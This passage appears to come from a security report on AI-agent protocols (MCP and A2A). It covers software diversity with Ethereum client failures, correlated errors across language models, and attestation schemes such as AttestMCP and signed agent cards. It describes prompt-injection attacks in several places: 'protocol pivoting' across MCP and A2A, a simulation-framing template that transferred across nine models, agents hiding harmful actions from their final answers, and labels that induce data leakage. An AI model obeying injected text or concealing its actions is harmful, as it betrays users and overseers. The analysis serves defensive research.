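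Randomising memory addresses does little for most MCP software. Python and TypeScript manage memory automatically, which makes the memory errors it guards against rare. In a request forgery or a command injection, the program runs its code as written, wherever that code sits in memory. Even Heartbleed, a memory error, did not require the attacker to know an address, because OpenSSL returned whatever lay next to the message.

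Using different models can stop an injected instruction that works on only one of them. It does not fix a server that fetches any address it receives, because the server runs the same code whichever model calls it.

### One specification and many clients in Ethereum

Ethereum, a public blockchain, shows how independent implementations work in practice. Many computers keep its record of transactions in agreement without a central operator. Each computer runs a program called a client, which is unrelated to MCP clients. According to *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, separate teams write these clients in different programming languages from one specification. An execution client processes transactions, and a consensus client helps the network agree on which blocks of transactions to accept.

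The agreement comes from validators, who deposit the currency ether (ETH) and vote on blocks. A block becomes final, so that users can rely on it, once two-thirds of the voting weight supports it. If a bug stops a client used by validators with more than a third of that weight, the remaining validators cannot reach two-thirds, and the network stops finalising blocks until enough of the stopped validators recover.

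A client with more than two-thirds of the votes is more dangerous, because its validators can finalise an invalid block on their own. They are then stuck on an invalid chain. To return to the correct one, they must either accept a penalty, called slashing, or go through a slow and expensive withdrawal. The penalty grows with the share of validators that fail together, reaching the full 32 ETH at two-thirds.

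Ethereum therefore makes operators pay for some of the risk they create by running the same software, whereas buyers of Windows, in Geer and colleagues' account, did not have to. The incentive has not been strong enough to keep every client below a third of validators. When a bug in the execution client Nethermind took 8 per cent of validators offline in January 2024, 84 per cent were using its rival Geth, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. Nethermind's developers fixed the bug within four hours and the network carried on, but the same bug in Geth would have stopped finalisation.

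### Recent client bugs

On 4 December 2025, nearly all computers running the consensus client Prysm became overloaded. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* traces the failure to votes that referred to an old block. To check each vote, Prysm rebuilt an earlier state of the network, sometimes hundreds of times at once. Over about four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 expected blocks were missing and validators lost roughly 382 ETH in rewards.

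Voting participation fell to 75 per cent, about eight percentage points above the level at which finalisation stops. *Client diversity* had put Prysm's share at about 31 per cent in October, just below a third. Prysm's developers credit the other clients with preventing any noticeable effect on users. They also warn that Lighthouse, another consensus client, may have had more than 56 per cent of the network after the incident. A similar bug in Lighthouse would then have stopped finalisation.

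Separately written code gave much less protection in May 2023. Votes for old blocks overloaded both Prysm and Teku, clients written by different teams, and participation fell to 40 per cent one day and 30.7 per cent the next. Prysm ran only about a third of the network, so it could not have caused the whole drop. Finalisation stopped for about 25 minutes on the first day and about an hour on the second.

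Lighthouse kept working because it discarded the troublesome votes. Prysm's developers had designed their client to keep them so that it could follow several competing versions of the chain if the network split. The developers concluded that Lighthouse's choice was better on those two days but would have caused trouble in a real split. Each design was safer in a different emergency, which is a reason to have both on the network.

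Smaller clients have flaws too. In July 2026 the developers of Besu, the third most common execution client, released fixes for several weaknesses that could have made it unstable. Faridi (2026) reports in *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* that the security firm CertiK found them in its own tests.

Clients from separate teams can also depend on the same library. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) reports that AI agents at the Ethereum Foundation found a flaw in libp2p, the networking software beneath the consensus clients, that let an outsider crash a program remotely. OSV's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists the flaw in the version of libp2p written in the Rust programming language. Lighthouse and a smaller client, Grandine, have separate developers but are both written in Rust. If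 both use that version, the same attack would have crashed both.

A client's distance from a threshold is also hard to measure. Adrian, in *Ethereum Client-Diversität*, compared three estimates published on one website on 16 September 2026. Teku had 99.83 per cent of the network in the first and 53.86 per cent in the second, while Lighthouse led the third with 51.32 per cent. The first estimate came from Blockprint, a classifier that no longer works properly. Nine months earlier, Data Always (2025), in *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, had called Blockprint dead and recommended data from relays, services that pass blocks to validators and can identify which client each validator uses. MCP has no equivalent of these relays, so the shares of its kits among working systems are even less certain.

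### A flaw in Ethereum's rules

None of these bugs was in the specification. If the specification required clients to accept a harmful block, every correct client would accept it, whatever language its developers had used. If it required an enormous calculation, as DNSSEC did in the KeyTrap case, every correct client would have to perform it, though some might do so faster.

Such a flaw would probably be harder to repair than KeyTrap. DNS vendors could each ship a patch that slightly violated the standard, since a resolver can refuse an answer without disturbing other resolvers. An Ethereum client that refused a block the others accepted would split from the common chain, so the client teams would have to change the rule together. Prysm's repair in December 2025 shows a milder form of this constraint. The specification required clients to process the votes that had overloaded Prysm, so its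 developers could not ignore them and instead found a way to check them using fewer resources.

### One family or four

To see what diversity changes, suppose that all systems belong to one family, such as users of the same kit, and that each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw that lets attackers into every system.

If the systems instead belong to four equal families, each with an independent 5 per cent annual chance of an incident, the probability that none has an incident is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore 18.5 per cent. Each incident affects a quarter of the systems, so the expected loss is 4 × 5 per cent × ¼, which is still 5 per cent of systems a year.

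| | One family | Four equal families |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one incident in a year | 5% | 18.5% |
| Share of systems that one flaw reaches | 100% | 25% |
| Expected share of systems hit per year | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that every system is hit in the same year | 5% | 1 in 160,000 |

This is a large improvement for a population that can manage without some of its members. If travellers can get a room as long as half of all booking agents work, a service with one family fails in one year out of 20. With four families, it fails only when at least three of them fail in the same year, which happens about once in 2,000 years. A backup from a different family helps in the same way, because it reduces the share of years in which both systems fail from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

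Diversity makes it more likely that some service continues, but it also raises the risk for a defender who loses everything at the first breach. Suppose a company runs four agents, each with access to the same customer records. If all four use the same kit, an attacker can steal the records in 5 per cent of years. If each uses a different kit, a flaw in any one of them is enough, and the chance rises to 18.5 per cent.

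A company can avoid this by requiring two differently built systems to approve each payment. An attacker then has to compromise both, which is possible in only 0.25 per cent of years. But a failure in either system blocks legitimate payments, and the chance of that is 9.75 per cent a year. Some Ethereum validators make a similar trade-off by consulting several clients and voting only when enough of them agree.

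These figures leave out flaws that all the families share. Suppose 1 percentage point of the original risk comes from the specification and 4 from the kits. Four families still cut the chance that everyone is hit from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, but more families would hardly reduce it further. Independent kits therefore help most when most of the risk comes from the kits' own code.

### Compatibility and divided review

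The calculation also assumes that each of the four families is as safe as a single one would be. If splitting the reviewers between four kits raised each kit's yearly risk from 5 to 8 per cent, the expected loss would rise to 8 per cent of systems and the chance of at least one incident would reach 28 per cent. The chance of all four failing together would still be tiny, so a regulator might accept this trade-off, but a company worried about its average loss would not.

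Baxevanis gives some evidence that closer review makes code safer. When the Ethereum Foundation ran its AI agents on mature, heavily audited code, almost none of the flaws they reported were real, while more were real in code that fewer people had examined. Agents make it easier to search several implementations, but their findings still need review. Most of the reports were wrong, duplicated or irrelevant, and people made the final decision on each one.

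*Client diversity*, however, points out that a dominant client puts great strain on one small team of developers. Four teams with their own maintainers and funding may do more review in total than one. Whether new kits divide the existing reviewers or attract more depends largely on who pays for them.

Choosing a rarer protocol can have a similar drawback. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two lesser-known protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. Agora's design assumes that participants cooperate and does not define which attackers it should resist. A company that adopted Agora to escape a flaw in MCP could end up with less protection overall.

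More implementations also mean more combinations to test. A client built with any of the ten official MCP kits that Yang and colleagues examined may connect to a server built with any other, so every change to the protocol has to work in 100 pairings. Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade was followed by problems in two clients. Prysm failed in December 2025, just after the upgrade, and *Fusaka Client Bugs post mainnet* lists a separate bug in Nimbus.

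Correct clients can cause trouble for one another. In May 2023 Lighthouse sent votes for old blocks whenever its execution client stopped responding. The votes were valid, but Prysm and Teku could not handle large numbers of them. A team that tested only with its own software might never have seen this traffic.

Adding protocols takes more work than adding kits, because kits share a message format. If every agent and tool had to support two protocols, developers would need about twice as many implementations. They could instead build a bridge that translates between the two, but every message would then depend on the bridge.

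### When an attacker can enter by either protocol

MCP and A2A do different jobs, as *A2ABreak* explains, so running both does not give a company a backup for either. If MCP fails, A2A cannot read the company's database instead. When a task passes through both, a flaw in either can be enough to compromise it, as with the four agents that shared customer records.

Mohiuddin's IETF draft, listed under the name Syed, calls the resulting attack "protocol pivoting". An agent that uses MCP reads text containing an injected instruction, which makes it call a tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request because it comes from the first. The attacker doesn't have to break into the second agent, which may go on to negotiate with an outside company under the first agent's identity.

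The attack can also go in the other direction. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint on the same idea, describes a malicious agent that impersonates a trusted one over A2A and gains access to MCP tools. If MCP and A2A each had an independent 5 per cent yearly chance of a serious flaw, a system that attackers could enter through either would face a 9.75 per cent yearly chance of a serious flaw in at least one of them.

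Zheng and colleagues built mathematical models of such combinations, covering each protocol's rules and the software that carries information between protocols. A program then searched the models for sequences of steps that broke a security property. For MCP with A2A, it found violations of seven of the nine properties. In one sequence, an instruction injected into a tool's output leads an agent to delegate more authority than it should. Across eight combinations, 30 of 43 properties failed.

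Two MCP servers connected in a chain failed five of seven properties, so connecting systems is risky even when they use the same protocol. The researchers reproduced failures of chained MCP servers on running software, but found the failures of MCP with A2A only in their model. They also chose the properties, most of which no protocol requires. The lack of requirements is part of the problem they describe, since none of the protocols specifies who should enforce security across the boundary between systems.

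*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested the boundary with real models. Each model read an invented customer record through MCP, then chose whether to message another agent over A2A or stop. The records contained the same details, but some began with a line marking them confidential, some began with a line marking them as fine to share, and some had no label.

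| Model | Copied details from records marked confidential | No label | Marked fine to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The protocols were the same in every trial, so the differences between rows come from the models and their settings. Sharing a record marked as shareable is not necessarily a mistake. But anyone who could add that marking to a private record might get some models to send it out. Mahapatra did not test this. The zeros also don't rule out sharing, because the test counted only exact copies and would have missed a paraphrase.

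In an earlier experiment, messages from the other agent falsely claimed that someone had already approved an action. In 319 trials, none of the four models asked to use a tool that changed anything. Mahapatra does not take this as evidence of resistance, because the models did not request such a tool under any condition.

### Errors that different models share

Agents that use different protocols, such as MCP and A2A, can still run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents on similar models fail on the same inputs. Choosing models from different companies helps only if those models make different mistakes.

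*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

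Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern holds, companies that each pick the best available model will share more mistakes as models improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors were also strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures may exaggerate the similarity, because two models that gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without favouring any outcome.

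*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general objection, similar to Eckhardt and Lee's point about difficult inputs. Hard questions alone can make two models agree more often than chance predicts, so whether their agreement looks excessive depends on how researchers allow for difficulty and which models and questions they include. The cause matters less for security, because an attacker who finds an input that defeats two models benefits whether the models fail because they share training data or because the input is hard.

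Copies of a single model add very little variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. With r = 0.68, the bracketed term in the variance formula is about 7 for ten agents, so they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ 7). A group of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one agent at 70.2 per cent.

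### Whether injected text works on several models

Two tests directly measured whether models share a weakness to prompt injection, which shared mistakes in a quiz do not prove. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also keep any sign of it out of the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

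The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, in which the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation, succeeded against nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes to the wording.

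Contestants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it to another, which may make the models look more alike than they are. They could also see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real attacker usually can't do. But the second test found the same pattern.

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), six models carried out 630 tasks on copies of popular websites that contained injected text. Attacks that hijacked GPT-5, the most resistant model, also hijacked the others 82.5 per cent of the time on average. The average was 39.1 per cent for attacks that hijacked DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant model.

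An attacker can develop an instruction against the strongest model and expect it to work on many weaker ones, which limits the protection a mixture of models provides. Variety stops some attacks on weak models from reaching strong ones, but a company with a weak model would usually gain more by switching to a strong model than by choosing one its competitors do not use. All the models in these two tests are now out of date, so the rates may have changed.

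The results also give a rough estimate of r for two models from different companies. The injected text hijacked GPT-5 in 80 of the 630 tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 128, and both in 72. If the two had failed independently, the overlap would have been about 16. For this pair r is 0.66, but for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 it is only about 0.35.

Suppose a company used GPT-5 as its agent and allowed an action only if Claude Sonnet 3.7, reading the same page, chose the same one. On these figures, the second model would have stopped only 8 of the 80 successful attacks. A second model told to look for attacks, or one shown the proposed action but not the page, might have stopped more.

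## What attestation can prove

Attestation provides verifiable evidence, usually a digital signature, of who made a component, what it may do or which code it is running. This evidence helps establish whether a server or agent is what it appears to be, which repairs, sandboxes and a mixture of software do not.

An author signs a text by using a private key, which is a long secret number, in a calculation on the text and publishing the result. Anyone with the matching public key can check that result. The check fails if someone has changed even one character of the text or signed it with a different key.

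Suppose a hotel chain signs the statement "this server only looks up room prices". A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those exact words. The reader still has to know that the key belongs to the hotel chain, and a thief who copied the key could produce equally valid signatures. The signature also remains valid if the statement is false, for example because the server issues refunds too.

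A company deciding whether to connect its agent to this server may want evidence for four separate claims: that the hotel chain published the server, that its tool descriptions are the ones the company's staff approved, that it has permission to do what it attempts, and that it is running the right code.

### Who published a server

The official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) checks that publishers have the right to use a name. Publishers must log in through GitHub or prove that they control a web domain. A GitHub user called alice can publish only under names that begin with "io.github.alice". A domain owner puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then signs in with the private key. To publish under a GitHub organisation's name, a person must now be one of its owners, because ordinary members could otherwise overwrite the organisation's servers.

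The registry stores descriptions of servers, not their code. A local server's code is often in a package catalogue such as npm. Model Context Protocol requires an npm package to contain the server's registry name, which prevents people from listing someone else's package as their own. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still describes the registry as a preview.

These checks do not include a review of the code. QVeris' *MCP Registry*, a vendor's guide, notes that the registry may remove malware but generally does not remove servers for known vulnerabilities.

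Many people find servers through other catalogues, and some of those check very little. OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it. An identity check like the official registry's would have blocked the entry only if it had used another publisher's name, because anyone can open a GitHub account and publish under their own name.

A verified name also does little to protect a user who misreads it. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed installation guides for ways that malicious servers could reach users, and the largest category, at 34 per cent, was near-identical names in package catalogues.

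### Whether a tool has changed since approval

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signed tool definitions to MCP to reveal changes made after a user has approved a server. The developer would sign a tool's name, description, input schema, version number and list of permissions together. The client would check the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and store a hash of the definition that the user approved. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes whenever the text does. If a later definition had a different hash, the client would ask for approval again, even if the version number was the same.

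Signing tool descriptions would help if an attacker broke into a hotel chain's server and added a hidden instruction to one of them. As long as the chain kept its private key on another machine, the attacker could not sign the altered description, and clients could reject it.

ETDI might not catch the attack that Bhatt and colleagues use as an example. A user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper. Weeks later, the provider alters the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents and uploads financial files. The name, description and version number stay the same, so the signed definition still matches. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's programming interface, but a tool can copy files without changing the inputs it accepts or the results it returns. A sandbox that blocked access to the documents folder would be more reliable against this attack.

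MCP does not require signed definitions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, found no mandatory cryptographic check of a server's identity or content, and none of the changes listed for the July 2026 revision added one. Frequent updates would also make ETDI tiresome to use, because every change to a definition would produce another request for approval. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that developers had modified about a third of the tools it tracked.

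### Signed agent cards

A2A goes further by including signatures in the protocol. They help guard against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to receive work meant for that agent. Ghumare dates the card's signature field to version 0.3, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists signed cards among the security improvements in version 1.0, released in March 2026. Two programs may write the same card with different spacing or in a different order, which would break a signature. Under version 1.0, both sides therefore convert the card to a standard form before signing or checking it.

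The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to sign their cards but doesn't require it, and recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Clients that verify signatures must follow set steps and must not use expired or revoked keys. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, describes signing and verifying as separate options that developers must each turn on, so an agent may sign its card for clients that never check the signature.

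Attackers can fool even a client that checks signatures. A signature may come with a web address where the client can download the public key. An attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the replacement with a new key and give an address for that key, and the signature will pass the check. To prevent this, the client has to know in advance which keys or addresses belong to the real agent. Ghumare similarly says that a signature protects the card's contents, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

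### What a server may do

A certificate can also list the tools, files and other resources an agent may use, as *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The agent's developer can issue the certificate, or the company that runs the agent can inspect it and sign its own. Software running with the agent must then enforce the list, because a signed list alone doesn't restrain the agent.

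Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP to address the weaknesses they found in MCP's specification. It combines a certificate with several other safeguards. To get a server certified, a company proves to an issuer that it controls its web domain, while an open-source developer links the server to an account in a package catalogue and verifies their identity. The certificate names the server, lists the types of feature it may use and has an expiry date. A client can then refuse a sampling request from a server certified only for tools and documents. These categories are broad, since "tools" includes both looking up a price and deleting a database.

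Each message then includes the server's name, the time, a random number and a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The client recalculates the code to check that nobody has altered the message. Unlike a signature, this code requires both sides to have the same secret key. Maloyan and Namiot's sample certificate contains no key, so a complete design would also need a way to tie the secret key to the certified server.

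An attacker who cannot alter a message might still record it and send it again, for example to make an old payment confirmation look new. AttestMCP's client therefore rejects messages more than 30 seconds old. It also stores 1,000 random numbers from each server and rejects any message that repeats one. If a server sent more than about 33 messages a second, the client would discard some numbers before their messages expired, so it would need to store more numbers for a busy connection.

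AttestMCP also labels each sampling request with the server that sent it, so the host can distinguish it from the user's words. Finally, it requires the user's permission before information passes from one server to another. A host could enforce this isolation rule without certificates.

Most servers would have no certificate at first, so AttestMCP has three modes. The client accepts uncertified servers with a warning in permissive mode, asks the user to confirm in prompt mode, and refuses them in strict mode. Once a server has presented a certificate, the client warns the user if any later connection lacks one. That warning does not protect a user who installs a malicious server that never had a certificate. Maloyan and Namiot expect users to stay in permissive mode if most servers remain uncertified, which would cancel the benefit.

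### How much of the gain comes from isolation

Maloyan and Namiot repeated their attack scenarios with AttestMCP added to the client.

| Type of attack | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a document | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool result | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling request | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

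The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds for a message that needed a new certificate check and 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the result. Maloyan and Namiot put a model's usual response time at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, so users would not notice either delay. The delays don't include the time a person needs to read and approve a transfer, which is much longer.

Certificates and message codes probably did not produce most of the improvement. When an attacker hides an instruction in a document, an honest server fetches the document and sends it in a correctly authenticated message, so the model still reads the instruction. Yet the success rate of these attacks fell by 29.4 percentage points. The isolation rule is a more likely cause, because it can stop the model from using a second server to carry out the instruction.

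The cross-server result also suggests that isolation caused the improvement, since Maloyan and Namiot reported the same 8.7 per cent rate for a complete ban on transfers between servers. If the AttestMCP test used such a ban, the certificates and codes added nothing measurable against these attacks. If it used the default rule of asking the user, isolation alone would have cut the rate to 31.7 per cent, which is 56 per cent of the improvement. Other parts of AttestMCP would then have to explain the rest.

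Certificates and origin marks probably helped more against sampling attacks, since a client can refuse sampling requests from servers not certified to make them. But this benefit will shrink as developers stop using sampling, which is deprecated.

A better test would run the same scenarios with isolation alone, with certificates and message codes alone, and with everything together. It should also give the hostile servers valid certificates, because an attacker can register a domain and apply for one. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attempts to bypass AttestMCP. They acknowledge that it cannot stop a certified server from supplying malicious content.

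### Which code is running

Remote attestation provides more recent evidence of what a machine is running than a certificate issued months earlier, because the machine reports on its own software. *RFC 9334*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from January 2023, sets out the general design. The machine, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of approved programs. The relying party, for example a hotel chain's booking system, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to deal with the machine.

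A compromised program could report false information about itself, so the evidence has to start with a component that attackers cannot easily change. In one example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) before running it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which could in turn measure an application.

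For an MCP server written in Python, the measurements would have to include the server's own code and its development kit, because the Python interpreter is the same whichever program it runs. Measurements taken at startup would not detect changes an attacker made in memory afterwards.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, the server obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to each client. In the background-check model, the client receives the server's evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work because the server can reuse its result. But a server approved on Monday could still be showing the same result on Tuesday, after researchers had announced a flaw in its software. A new background check would catch this if the verifier had updated its list.

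Neither MCP's registry nor A2A's signed cards provide this kind of evidence. A developer can sign a card that lists a version number, but the signature shows only that the developer published that number.

### Refusing systems with a known flaw

Remote attestation could speed up the last step of a repair, when the owners of many separate systems install it. Birkholz and colleagues describe network operators who want to keep vulnerable devices off their networks. A hotel chain could likewise refuse agents that run a version of an MCP kit with a known flaw, which would give the agents' owners a strong reason to update.

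However, refusing all the faulty agents at once could cause the kind of simultaneous failure that the hotel chain wants to avoid. Suppose 400 of 1,000 booking agents use the faulty version and every hotel blocks them on the day researchers disclose the flaw. Travellers lose all 400 agents that day, even if nobody attacks the agents. Birkholz and colleagues mention reduced access as an alternative. Hotels could let the 400 agents check prices but not make payments until their owners install the fix.

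Researchers could also use the evidence to learn which kits and versions are in use, which they cannot learn from download figures and code repositories. Attackers could use the same information as a list of targets, and many companies would object to disclosing details that A2A lets them keep private. In the passport model, a verifier could tell partners that an agent had passed without revealing its version.

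Genuine, correctly signed software can still be unsafe. A verifier could have confirmed that every client exposed to MCP's mix-up flaw was running its developer's unaltered code. Refusing those clients would have protected their partners, but it would have cut off software that followed the standard. The flaw would also have stayed in the specification until the maintainers changed it.

### DigiNotar and the dependence on issuers

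Attestation usually depends on someone who vouches for the keys. Publishers in MCP's registry rely on GitHub or the domain name system, so anyone who takes over a publisher's GitHub account or domain can publish under that publisher's name. With remote attestation, verifiers usually trust the hardware manufacturer. If thousands of companies trust the same issuer, one break-in there can expose them all, even if they run different software.

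Such a break-in happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report on the breach, dates the intruder's entry to 17 June and the first false certificate to 10 July. The intruder gained control of all eight servers that managed certificates. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out others. MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* reports that a single account with a weak password could control all the certificate servers.

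Attackers used a false certificate for Google's domain, issued by DigiNotar, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. Browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any issuer they trusted, so a website that chose a careful issuer was still exposed to the mistakes of every other one.

The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, and false certificates could look almost identical to genuine ones, so nobody could be sure which to trust. Browser makers stopped accepting any of DigiNotar's certificates, including those it had issued for Dutch government services. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the further disruption this caused. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately and notes that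 the breach bankrupted it.

### Central, federated and decentralised issuers

Maloyan and Namiot compare three ways to certify MCP servers. They prefer a federation in which companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains certify servers for their own products and recognise one another's certificates. A single central issuer, another of the three, is simple and can easily revoke certificates, but a break-in there affects everyone.

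This mutual recognition could recreate the weakness DigiNotar exposed. Suppose five issuers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in every year. If every client accepts all five, the chance that an attacker can forge certificates that work everywhere is 4.9 per cent a year (1 − 0.99⁵), compared with 1 per cent for one equally secure central issuer. If each client accepts only one of the five, the chance of at least one break-in is still 4.9 per cent, but each break-in exposes only about a fifth of clients.

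A federation can reduce this risk by limiting what each issuer may certify. Birkholz and colleagues describe a design in which a system's record of a trusted issuer can include such limits. If clients accepted JetBrains' certificates only for servers in its own catalogue, a break-in at JetBrains would not let an attacker impersonate a server in Anthropic's catalogue.

Federation also makes it easier to remove a compromised issuer, because servers certified by the others keep working. A server's owner could hold certificates from two issuers. If clients accepted either one, the server could keep working after losing one issuer. If they required both, a forger would have to compromise both issuers, but losing either issuer would cut the server off.

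In a decentralised web of trust, users vouch for one another's keys and there is no official issuer to attack. Maloyan and Namiot object that this is complicated for users, who must judge whose word to accept. Many would probably keep the default list in their host application, making its developer a central issuer in practice. A company can also sign its own certificates, as Neelou and colleagues allow. A break-in at an outside issuer would not affect those certificates, but the company would have to inspect every agent itself, and other companies would have little reason to trust the result.

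Whichever arrangement MCP's developers chose, issuers could revoke only the false certificates they knew about. Maloyan and Namiot propose a four-hour limit for emergency revocations. DigiNotar detected its intruder on 19 July 2011 and revoked the false certificates it had found, but it missed the one for Google, which was still valid when someone posted it publicly on 28 August. A four-hour limit would not have helped, because the four hours would have begun only when someone found the certificate.
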